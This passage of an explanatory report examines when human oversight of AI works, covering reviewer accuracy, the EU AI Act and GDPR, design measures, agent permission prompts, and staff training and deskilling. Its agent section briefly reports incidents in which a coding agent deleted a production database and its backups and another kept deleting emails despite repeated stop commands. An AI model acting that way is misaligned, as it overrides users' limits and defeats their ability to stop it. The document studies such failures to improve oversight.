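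h × e > f × (1 − e)

With the original system, she would fix 30 outputs and spoil 47.5, raising the total number of errors from 50 to 67.5. With the improved system, the total would rise from 10 to 56.5. At a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, her changes would reduce errors only if the system got more than about 7.7% of its outputs wrong. Few reviewers do this much harm, since someone who rechecks a correct output will often realise that it was correct. But the calculation shows why letting reviewers overrule outputs can have very different effects from letting them only flag outputs.

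The hotel-review result supports some people's view that reviewers should not be able to overrule an AI system that outperforms them, at least for narrow tasks in which everybody has the same information and all mistakes are about equally serious. The case is weaker for other tasks, where a reviewer may have information that the system lacks. For example, a caseworker may have learned from a phone call that a claimant's payslip contained a mistake. Her average accuracy across all claims is a poor guide to whether she is right about this one.

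An organisation also needs good evidence that the system performs better on the organisation's own cases. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff about patients who may have a life-threatening reaction to infection, was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Removing the doctors' right to disagree with it would have been a serious mistake. But the doctors had not exposed these failures, because each saw only one alert at a time.

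### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of these experiments contained far more AI errors than a useful product would. Participants who keep finding errors may stay alert, which would make the measured hit rates too high for ordinary work. But researchers often choose errors that are hard to spot, and a real system may make more obvious ones, which would make the measured rates too low. The mix of cases can also affect reviewers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag an image if software has sorted the scans so that their pile contains more cancers than usual.

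Experiments are also short. Ten emissions tables or 16 medical questions take well under an hour, while the caseworkers in the hypothetical benefits office had been approving good drafts for weeks. A short test can't show whether people check less after six months with a reliable system or get better at recognising its typical mistakes.

Workplaces offer help that experiments usually exclude. Chanda et al. told their physicians not to consult colleagues or textbooks, and a doctor in a clinic could also have asked the patient another question. But workplaces also add pressures. Participants in an experiment lose nothing by rejecting a suggestion. A doctor who disagrees with an opioid-risk score may fear for her licence, and a caseworker who questions every tenth letter may fall behind her targets.

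The choice of tasks also limits the evidence. Researchers need questions with known answers to count errors, so they tend to use quizzes, images and multiple-choice decisions. Much of the text that AI now drafts cannot be checked against a known answer. Two competent lawyers could disagree about whether a paragraph in a contract is wrong or merely clumsy, so the measured share of errors caught would depend on who decided what counted as an error.

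Field trials can avoid some of these problems by measuring what happens to real people. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, radiologists read mammograms either with AI support or in the usual way, with two radiologists per image. Sánchez reports that AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would suggest that radiologists had missed something, were no more common with AI support than with standard reading.

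This trial is much stronger evidence about AI in breast screening than the 2023 experiment, which used invented suggestions. It shows that people and software can work well together, even though wrong advice sometimes misleads experts. But the trial tested the whole screening process, including how the software sorted the images and how many radiologists read each one. It did not measure how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes, and its good results may be due more to the software making few mistakes than to radiologists catching them.

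## What makes human oversight effective?

A reviewer needs more than the power to reject an output. The caseworkers in the invented benefits office could stop any letter, but the newer ones didn't know how to work out a claim. Doctors who use NarxCare know their patients, but some are afraid to contradict its opioid-risk score. These two groups need different kinds of help, and simply requiring a human in the loop provides neither.

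### Four conditions, applied to a loan officer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The table applies these to a loan officer who reviews an AI system's recommendations before her bank replies to applicants.

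| Condition | What it means | When the loan officer lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | Head office automatically reverses her changes |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Her screen shows "Refuse: 38/100" but no payslips |
| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out | She is too exhausted to concentrate |
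| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests due weight | Her bonus depends only on how few of her borrowers default |

The bonus matters because wrong approvals and wrong refusals mostly harm different people. If she approves a loan and the borrower defaults, the bank loses money and she loses part of her bonus. If she lets a wrong refusal through, most of the harm falls on the applicant, who may never find out that it was wrong. The bonus therefore gives her an incentive to favor refusals, which more training would not change.

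Sterz and colleagues distinguish a false option from an unattractive one. A stop button that does nothing gives its operator no causal power, but a working one does, even if pressing it halts an expensive production line. By this standard, a loan officer whose manager complains about every override still has causal power, although she may stop using it. The bank would have to change how it treats overrides, because giving her more authority on paper would not help.

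Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions to define moral responsibility, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the bank denies the officer information or real authority, it cannot fairly blame her for the result, and blaming her anyway creates a moral crumple zone. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) fits this account: participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The experiment measured how people perceived their role, not how many crashes they could have prevented.

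The four conditions are more useful for finding faults in oversight than for certifying that it works. Sterz and colleagues say a person has enough knowledge if she knows enough to achieve her objectives, so the definition alone can't establish whether an officer with ten minutes and three payslips has enough. The bank still has to measure how many wrong recommendations the officer catches.

### Oversight as several jobs

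In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also spread the work over three layers, because one reviewer cannot see everything.

- **Real-time oversight** deals with individual outputs. The loan officer does this when she changes a recommendation.
- **Systemic oversight** looks at many outputs together. An analyst might notice that the system has begun to refuse far more self-employed applicants, and have the developers retrain it.
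- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer could suspend the system if the pattern amounts to unlawful discrimination.

The second layer addresses a problem seen in the Commission's hiring and lending experiment, where professionals who saw one case at a time did not prevent discrimination. Someone still has to pass information between the layers. If the loan officer corrects the same mistake every week without reporting it, the analyst may never find out the system needs fixing.

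Gaube and colleagues also describe three goals, each harder than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects wrong outputs without spoiling good ones, well enough that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. A bank that promises synergy but plans only for handovers will probably be disappointed, because a loan officer who is ready to process loans by hand during a power cut may still be poor at spotting a wrong refusal.

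The researchers tried their framework on written cases from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case showed that two people with formal oversight duties might each leave a problem to the other. It is useful to discover this before a system goes live, but the exercise did not test whether the framework reduces errors at work.

They give the least guidance for cases where oversight is infeasible. For systems made of many interacting agents, they say that real-time oversight may not be possible and suggest building in guardrails before deployment. They do not say what regulators or designers should do when nobody can achieve meaningful oversight, so an organisation that reaches this conclusion has no clear instruction to abandon the system.

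### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. It has five paragraphs:

1. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
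3. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
4. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:
   - (a) understand its abilities and limits and monitor it for problems
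   - (b) remain aware of automation bias
   - (c) interpret its output correctly
   - (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
   - (e) intervene or bring it to a safe stop
5. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

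The exception to paragraph 5 covers settings in which a false match can cause great harm, such as a wrongful arrest. Where the rule applies, the word "separately" is important because two officers who look at the same suggested match, one after the other, may make the same mistake, especially if the second knows what the first decided.

Paragraph 4(b) is unusual in naming a particular psychological bias. Sterz and colleagues think it fits poorly with the more technical requirements, since exhaustion, lack of motivation and other biases matter too. The paragraph also requires only awareness of the bias, so a loan officer may know that people tend to follow machines and still follow the one they are using at the end of a long day.

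Sterz and colleagues find that the list matches their first three conditions fairly well but barely addresses intentions. The list covers a system's output but not its input, although the loan officer may need to know that the system used an old payslip. It also sets no minimum review time. A separate article requires deployers to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. Allowing only 20 seconds per application would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, but a court may have to decide where the limit lies.

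The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including credit and recruitment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it has postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Technical standards should eventually supply more detail, but the one on human oversight was still a working draft in early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues.

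### "Meaningful" involvement under data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives the loan applicant some protection. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The main exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even where a contract or consent permits the decision, the applicant can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result.

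A rule that covers only "solely" automated decisions has a loophole, because a company could avoid it by employing someone to click "approve". European data-protection regulators closed this loophole in guidelines that they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the system's result without any real influence over it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

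In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a step before the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender then refused her one. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led a bank to refuse in almost every case.

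The Court of Justice wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender how the score worked, and the lender might not know. The judgment also means that Article 22 can still apply when an employee makes the final decision. The score effectively settles the matter if the loan officer refuses everyone below 40, but it is one piece of evidence among several if she gives real weight to payslips, savings and the applicant's explanation.

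A regulator would learn more from a sample of files in which the score conflicts with the other evidence than from the overall rate of agreement. If the officer follows the score in nearly all of the sampled files, her involvement is probably not meaningful. A high overall rate of agreement does not prove this, because the system may usually be right.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He argued that such policies can make things worse, and that they "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the algorithms (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025). An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable system by pointing out that an official makes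 the final decision, and can then blame that official for missing an error.

Green proposed two-stage institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This would shift the burden of proof from individual reviewers, who must currently catch whatever goes wrong, to the institution that wants the system.

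People do sometimes catch errors. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff at an American child-welfare hotline whose screening tool had displayed some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when its score was wrong. They also had information from the calls and other records, so they didn't depend on the score alone. Oversight succeeded in this workplace, but that is compatible with Green's proposal, because the agency could have presented such results as evidence.

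Sterz and colleagues accept that the findings on human oversight are mixed, but warn against dismissing it before anyone has worked out what makes it effective. Kandikatla and Radeljić propose matching the type of oversight to the level of risk, with a human in the loop for medium- and high-risk systems and a human on the loop for low-risk ones. This would direct scarce reviewers to the most serious decisions, but it does not answer Green's objection, because reviewers may be unable to tell good outputs from bad even when a decision is too important to leave to a machine.

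A more practical difficulty is that reviewers may become less careful after months of good outputs, so the institution would have to repeat any test it ran before deployment. It also needs to examine how it makes decisions now. If loan officers working alone wrongly refuse 12% of sound applicants, and officers with the AI system wrongly refuse 8%, rejecting the system because its oversight is imperfect would harm applicants. Green's demand for evidence still holds despite both objections, provided that the institution keeps testing and compares the results with decisions made without AI.

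### Which design measures have good evidence?

Asking the loan officer to reach her own view before she sees the recommendation may help prevent anchoring. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made users think first reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, though users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. But the physicians who tested CORA had all answered alone first, and some still gave up correct answers. The 2026 trial of AI-assisted diagnosis found a benefit in either order. Judging first is worth trying for difficult cases, but it saves little time because the officer still has to do the whole assessment herself.

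Explanations don't always help people catch an AI system's errors. In experiments published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues later had people solve mazes with AI help, and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the answer much easier to check. For example, a loan officer could check "monthly income €1,900, from the March payslip" against the payslip, while "income too low" would give her little to check.

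Showing how uncertain a system is can direct the overseer's attention, but only if the stated confidence is accurate. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system offers a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system proceeds alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. This has made decisions more accurate in certain tasks. But the probability is usually guaranteed only on average, so it can be lower for some groups. If 900 applicants are employees and 100 are self-employed, the sets could contain the correct answer for 96% of the employees and only 86% of the self-employed, and still reach 95% overall.

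Planted errors are mainly useful for measuring how many errors a reviewer catches. Airports already test their screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Suppose the bank plants 40 wrong recommendations over three months and the officer catches 24. She catches an estimated 60% of errors, although with so few tests the true rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%. If she also caught 30 real errors, there were probably about 50 in total, and she missed about 20. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The bank must also remove any planted errors she misses before they affect an applicant. Frequent tests might also keep her alert, but there is little direct evidence that this works for reviewers of AI output.

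The best field evidence supports concentrating human review on the riskiest cases. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, software sorted the images, which helped to cut radiologists' workload with no sign that more cancers were missed. A bank with 50 hours of officer time for 1,000 recommendations has three minutes for each. If it reviews only the 150 that look riskiest and 50 others chosen at random, it has 15 minutes for each. The random group is essential because it can reveal errors that the selection missed. If four of those 50 are wrong, about 68 of the 850 recommendations outside the risky group probably are too.

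Lending poses two further problems for sampling. The bank can't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid unless it experiments by approving a few it would otherwise refuse. Also, a refusal that nobody reviews is likely to be a solely automated decision under the GDPR, so the bank would need to rely on one of the exceptions. It could avoid this second problem by having an officer review every refusal and sampling only the approvals.

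Time pressure and quotas can undo all of these measures. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets may reward staff for accepting AI output quickly. Paperwork can have the same effect. In the emissions experiment, people let more errors through when they had to correct each figure they rejected. A bank that requires a written reason for every override could require an equally long one when the officer agrees with a doubtful recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how acceptance rates change as reviewers tire, rotating staff between tasks, and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits from an approval. These proposals are sensible, but their effect on missed errors still needs testing.

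Appeals bring in the person who knows the facts best. An applicant can see at once that the bank has used somebody else's debts. But when Michigan reviewed fraud findings that a computer had made alone and nobody had appealed, it reversed most of them, so the number of appeals is a poor guide to the number of errors. People also need to know how a decision was made before they can dispute it. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a woman in Austria who had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had been used. The court said a complex formula would not be enough. Appeals work best if the organisation also looks for other people with the same problem, which those in charge of Robodebt failed to do after tribunal rulings.

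### AI agents and the approval prompt

All these measures require a recommendation to review. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions before it produces anything the loan officer would recognise as a decision. Many agents ask for permission before each action, and approving these requests quickly becomes routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accept 93% of permission prompts.

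That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most of the proposed actions may be fine. Other evidence suggests fatigue plays a part. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt lacked information they needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks harmless, but the user who approves it also approves whatever is inside the script.

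Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people oversee an agent differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

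Anthropic interprets this as a change in the kind of oversight, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The data are consistent with that but don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so she has less need to interrupt. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as slow progress, which accounted for 17% of interruptions. The Decoder emphasised that experienced users do not intervene much more often, and even they let about 91% of turns run without interruption. The figures come from one company's product and mostly concern software, which people can test more easily than a lending decision.

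Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action an AI agent takes, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when customers use them freely, but the evidence on fatigue supports its argument. The alternative must still give people real control, and each part of it can fail.

Permissions restrict what an agent can do without asking. A bank might let its agent read loan files and email property valuers, but not transfer money. Two permitted actions can still be harmful in combination, for example if the agent reads an applicant's medical letter in a loan file and then emails it to a valuer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes more generally that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. According to a review of 21 proposals and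 five commercial agents described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), permissions set in advance may also fail to fit later circumstances.

Monitoring works only if a person has time to act. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly reported incidents. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent began deleting emails in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop. All 12 kinds of failure they identified occurred at both low and high autonomy, so keeping a person involved at each step does not prevent every kind of failure. Because their counts depend on which incidents people reported, they cannot show which level of autonomy is safer.

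Software can also review an agent's actions, but it makes mistakes. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, and the reviewer let 17% of them through. The company says the reviewer is no replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

Reversibility may be the most useful guide to which actions a person should review. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions in a sample of nearly a million appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four irreversible ones. A loan officer could examine four of them properly, but not all 500. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of the actions, and an irreversible action is not always easy to recognise in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*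 (2026) reports that major agent platforms are adding features that let users review a plan before the agent starts, see which actions are irreversible and redirect the agent during a task.

Organisations can also make more actions reversible. A company can keep backups that the agent has no permission to delete. The bank could hold refusal letters for a day before sending them, so that the loan officer could withdraw one, as long as she has time set aside to read them.

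## What goes wrong when untrained staff use AI, and does training help?

Holding refusal letters for a day gives a loan officer time to read them, but this helps only if she can recognise a wrong refusal and has the authority to stop it. Organisations often respond to a lack of either with a training course, which can teach her to recognise wrong refusals but can't give her the authority to stop them.

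### Three kinds of competence

A person who uses an AI system at work needs to know the subject and the tool's limits, and to have the authority to reject its output. For example, a hospital might use an AI tool to draft the list of medicines each patient takes home, and have a pharmacy technician read every draft.

| What the technician lacks | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | The draft adds ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner. She doesn't know that the combination can cause dangerous bleeding. |
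| Knowledge of the tool's limits | The draft includes penicillin. The patient's allergy appears only in a scanned letter, which the tool cannot read, but she assumes it has searched the whole file. |
| Authority | She notices the error, but only a doctor can hold back a list. The doctor misses her message, and the patient goes home with the wrong medicines. |

A pharmacist would spot the ibuprofen error at once. The penicillin error is harder to catch, because nothing in the draft looks wrong unless the reader knows what the tool left out. More pharmacology lessons would not help with that, but a line on the screen saying "scanned letters not included" might. Where the technician lacks authority, the hospital has to change its rules.

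*The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), a guide from the British government's communications service, Government Communications, describes similar failures in invented scenarios. In one, an analyst who knows little about a policy copies AI-generated research into an urgent briefing after a quick check for obvious errors. In another, a hiring manager has to check an AI tool's scores for job applicants, but her training is optional. She finds the scores plausible and changes none because she assumes her employer would not provide a tool that didn't work.

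Formal authority may not be enough either. The toolkit retells a story from a popular-science book about a junior pilot who knew his plane was running out of fuel. He hinted at it repeatedly but was too deferential to tell his captain it was an emergency, and the plane crashed. An employee with the right to reject an AI system's output may be just as reluctant to tell a manager that the new software is wrong.

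Knowing the subject helps but does not prevent every mistake, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment and the physicians who tested Chanda and colleagues' medical system showed.

Skill at using AI seems to be partly separate from knowledge of the subject. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either traditional resources or a language model. Participants' ability to get useful answers from the model, filter them and verify them predicted how much they improved, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. Results also varied less when participants received maps of the main concepts, which suggests that a simple aid can make up for some differences in skill.

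This does not mean a hospital can replace pharmacists with people who are good at using chatbots. The participants were learning a subject, and a learner can often look up a doubtful claim. A technician with two minutes for each list has to recognise which claims are doubtful. Anand and Idan also recommend short training in these skills. However, they measured the skills and did not assign them at random, so people who verify answers well may be more careful in general.

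### How common is untrained use?

In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of people in 47 countries, most employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had presented AI-generated work as their own. Fewer than half reported any training in AI.

KPMG sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if companies conclude they need more training and better policies. The answers also depend on what employees remembered and were willing to admit. Somebody who once sent an unchecked email and somebody who never checks anything could both say they had relied on AI without evaluating it. The survey is therefore better evidence that the behaviour is widespread than of how many errors it causes.

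Access to AI has spread faster than regular use. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft figures from 2024 in which more than 70% of knowledge workers had access to generative AI tools but only 20–30% reported regular productive use. Farach and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells one such tool, Copilot, and so has an interest in presenting low use as a problem that better training can solve. Some employees may instead have tried the tool and found that it did not help with their work.

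Unapproved use is harder to count because employees have reasons to hide it. Their employer may have banned the tool, and Schilke and Reimann's experiments showed that colleagues may trust them less if they admit to using AI. Suppose a company trains all 200 employees licensed to use an approved AI tool, while another 150 use free chatbots on their phones. The company can truthfully report that it has trained all its licensed users, but 43% of the employees who use AI for work have had no training.

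Those 150 employees also lack other safeguards. Nobody at the company has tested the chatbots on its work, told staff which tasks they do badly, or monitored their errors. A manager who doesn't know that a chatbot drafted a report has no reason to check its references with extra care. Banning the chatbots could make this worse if it mainly leads people to hide their use. Offering an equally convenient approved tool would probably make more of that use visible to the company, but an approved tool can also give people false confidence, as it did the hiring manager in the British toolkit.

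### Training has not made people immune to bad advice

In an early experiment, first released in 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied management consultants using AI. According to Farach and colleagues, AI improved the consultants' performance on tasks within its abilities but harmed it on tasks beyond them. An overview of how to use the tool did not prevent this harm.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between these tasks a "jagged technological frontier" because two tasks that seem equally difficult to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is of little use here, because the consultants needed to know whether the tool did this particular task badly. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so the boundary has moved, and a list of a tool's weaknesses can quickly go out of date.

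*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of people with much more training. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received correct recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

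Doctors with the correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average, against 73.3% for those with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the flawed recommendations did no harm in the three cases where the advice was correct, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points. Doctors did not have to use the recommendations, but about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research.

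The doctors in the trial lost 14 points when given bad advice, despite 20 hours of training. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same amount or far more.

A more encouraging result from Pakistan has the same problem. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports that in a trial with 58 doctors, those who used GPT-4o had a mean diagnostic score of 71%, compared with 43% for those who used conventional resources. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a preprint that seems to describe the same trial, states that the participants had already received AI training. The improvement therefore came from giving trained doctors access to the tool, and the trial does not show how untrained doctors would have done with the same access.

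To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to train a random half of the participants, then give both halves a mix of right and wrong advice, since people could catch every error by rejecting all the advice. Both halves would also need to use the AI tool. If researchers tested people without the tool before a course and with it afterwards, they would attribute the tool's effect to the course.

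### People who know about AI can still misjudge themselves

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) found that people using ChatGPT performed better but overestimated how well they had done. About 500 people answered logical reasoning questions from an American law-school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT, according to Live Science's *The more that people use AI*. The researchers had expected people with greater AI literacy to judge their own performance more accurately.

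Study participants with more technical knowledge of AI tended to be more confident and less accurate in judging their own performance, according to a commentary by WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station. This correlation does not show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, because people who are confident in general may also be more likely to learn about new technology. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggested in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems. For example, someone can explain how a language model predicts the next word and still not know whether its answer to a law-school question is right.

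Overconfidence matters because people decide for themselves when to check an answer or ask a colleague. It also makes feedback forms a poor way to evaluate a course. Even if staff leave a workshop feeling much better at spotting errors, their manager still needs to test whether they have improved.

### Where training and prompts have helped

A 2026 trial improved doctors' results by adding information at the moment of decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes 72 AI-trained doctors who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the 2025 trial, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Some doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues:

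- ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to give them realistic expectations
- a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models

Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The estimate is uncertain (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9 points), but it is direct evidence that trained people can do better with extra help. The trial tested the two cues together, so it is unclear which one made the difference.

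The coloured light may have helped mainly by showing doctors which recommendations were doubtful. That is useful, but it moves some of the checking from the doctor to three more AI systems, which can also make mistakes. If all three missed a drug interaction, a green light could make a wrong recommendation more convincing. A hospital would need to measure how often that happens before relying on the lights.

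The evidence on workplace training is weaker. Farach and colleagues ran an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. In one part, employees wrote a response to concerns about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and energy use. Some had learned Copilot's basic features, while others had learned to treat it as a "thought partner" and refine its answers through conversation.

The "thought partner" training was associated with higher document quality, but only among the best documents. The basic training group took part in the morning and the "thought partner" group in the afternoon, so the time of day could explain some of the difference. The groups also differed in how many people submitted a document. Another AI model graded the documents, and its scores were sensitive to their length.

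Even if the benefit is real, the experiment measured the quality of the documents, not how many AI errors people caught. The training also compared Copilot to a "smart intern", which may encourage people to give it more context and question its first attempt. But the comparison could also lead them to expect that Copilot, like an intern, will ask when it doesn't understand something. The experiment didn't test whether such comparisons make people check more or less carefully.

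In another part of the experiment, pairs of employees had to discuss a plan aloud and then ask Copilot to draft it from a transcript. They produced far fewer documents, and of lower quality, than pairs who worked however they liked. Of the 165 people whose behaviour the researchers could classify, only 37 used Copilot together as intended, and 77 could not meet online with their partner. Practical problems like this can make a sensible-looking procedure fail.

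The clearest improvements from training are among students and in narrow skills. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of teaching programming students to ask a chatbot for help with learning instead of for solutions. The share of prompts asking for help with learning rose by 8 to 51 percentage points, with larger gains from methods designed to involve students more actively. The improvement was still there six weeks later, but final exam results did not differ between the groups.

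*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a short school workshop improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in science problems. One measure was whether they noticed that a suggested prompt left out information the chatbot needed. However, timetables determined which students attended, all of them came from one school, and the test took place just two days later.

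Neither study involved staff whose job includes checking AI output. Still, Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that the hospital should have technicians practise on real drafts and not just watch a presentation. Judging by the exam results, writing better prompts did not make students measurably better at programming. Similarly, a technician could become excellent at questioning the drafting tool and still not know that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together.

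### Can experienced staff lose their skills?

Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task by leaving it to a machine. The newer caseworkers in the invented benefits office had a different problem, because they had never learned the task. A retired caseworker might recover her skill with a little practice, but a newcomer would have to learn it from the beginning.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could turn into cancer. In a study published in 2025, researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors found growths in a smaller share of patients in the later period, as one would expect if they had come to depend on the software.

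A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the software was responsible, because other things, most obviously the patients, may have changed at the same time. Suppose doctors find growths in 40% of patients over 60 and in 20% of younger ones. If the share of patients over 60 drops from 60% to 30%, the overall detection rate drops from 32% to 26%, even though the doctors are just as skilled. Researchers can adjust for age, but not for every difference between patients. Once the software was available, doctors may also have chosen to use it for certain kinds of patient, leaving an unusual group for the procedures without it.

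A comparison with clinics that had never adopted the software would have been more convincing. The most reliable test would be to give AI to a random half of a group of doctors for a year, then have all of them work without it.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a chatbot helped people identify misinformation over four weeks. They did much better with its help, but their accuracy without it declined over the same period. The decline was sharper just after a conversation with the chatbot (7.7 percentage points per step) than before one (3.5 points). The researchers suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of this, so the larger figure probably overstates any lasting loss of skill. The analysis was exploratory, and the task was not part of anyone's job.

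AI can benefit patients overall even when it causes deskilling. In an invented example, a doctor finds growths in 28% of patients on her own and in 34% with AI. After a year with the software, she finds them in only 24% when she works alone. If AI is available for 90% of procedures, her average is 33%, which is still above her original 28%. Patients would be worse off overall only if AI were available for fewer than 40% of procedures.

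Losing a skill matters more when staff need it to check the AI tool's work. A doctor who has become worse at spotting growths may also be worse at noticing the ones that the software misses. Staff also need the skill if the tool breaks down, becomes too expensive or goes offline after an attack. For these reasons, Government Communications advises organisations to plan for working without their AI tools and to keep a record of critical skills.

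Staff need to keep using a skill to retain it. The hospital could have technicians write one medicine list in ten from the patient's file before seeing the tool's draft. This would take extra time, but it would show whether their ability was declining and might reveal mistakes in the drafts. One in ten is only a guess, and finding out how much practice a particular skill needs would take testing.

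### Is skill loss mainly a risk when AI assists people?

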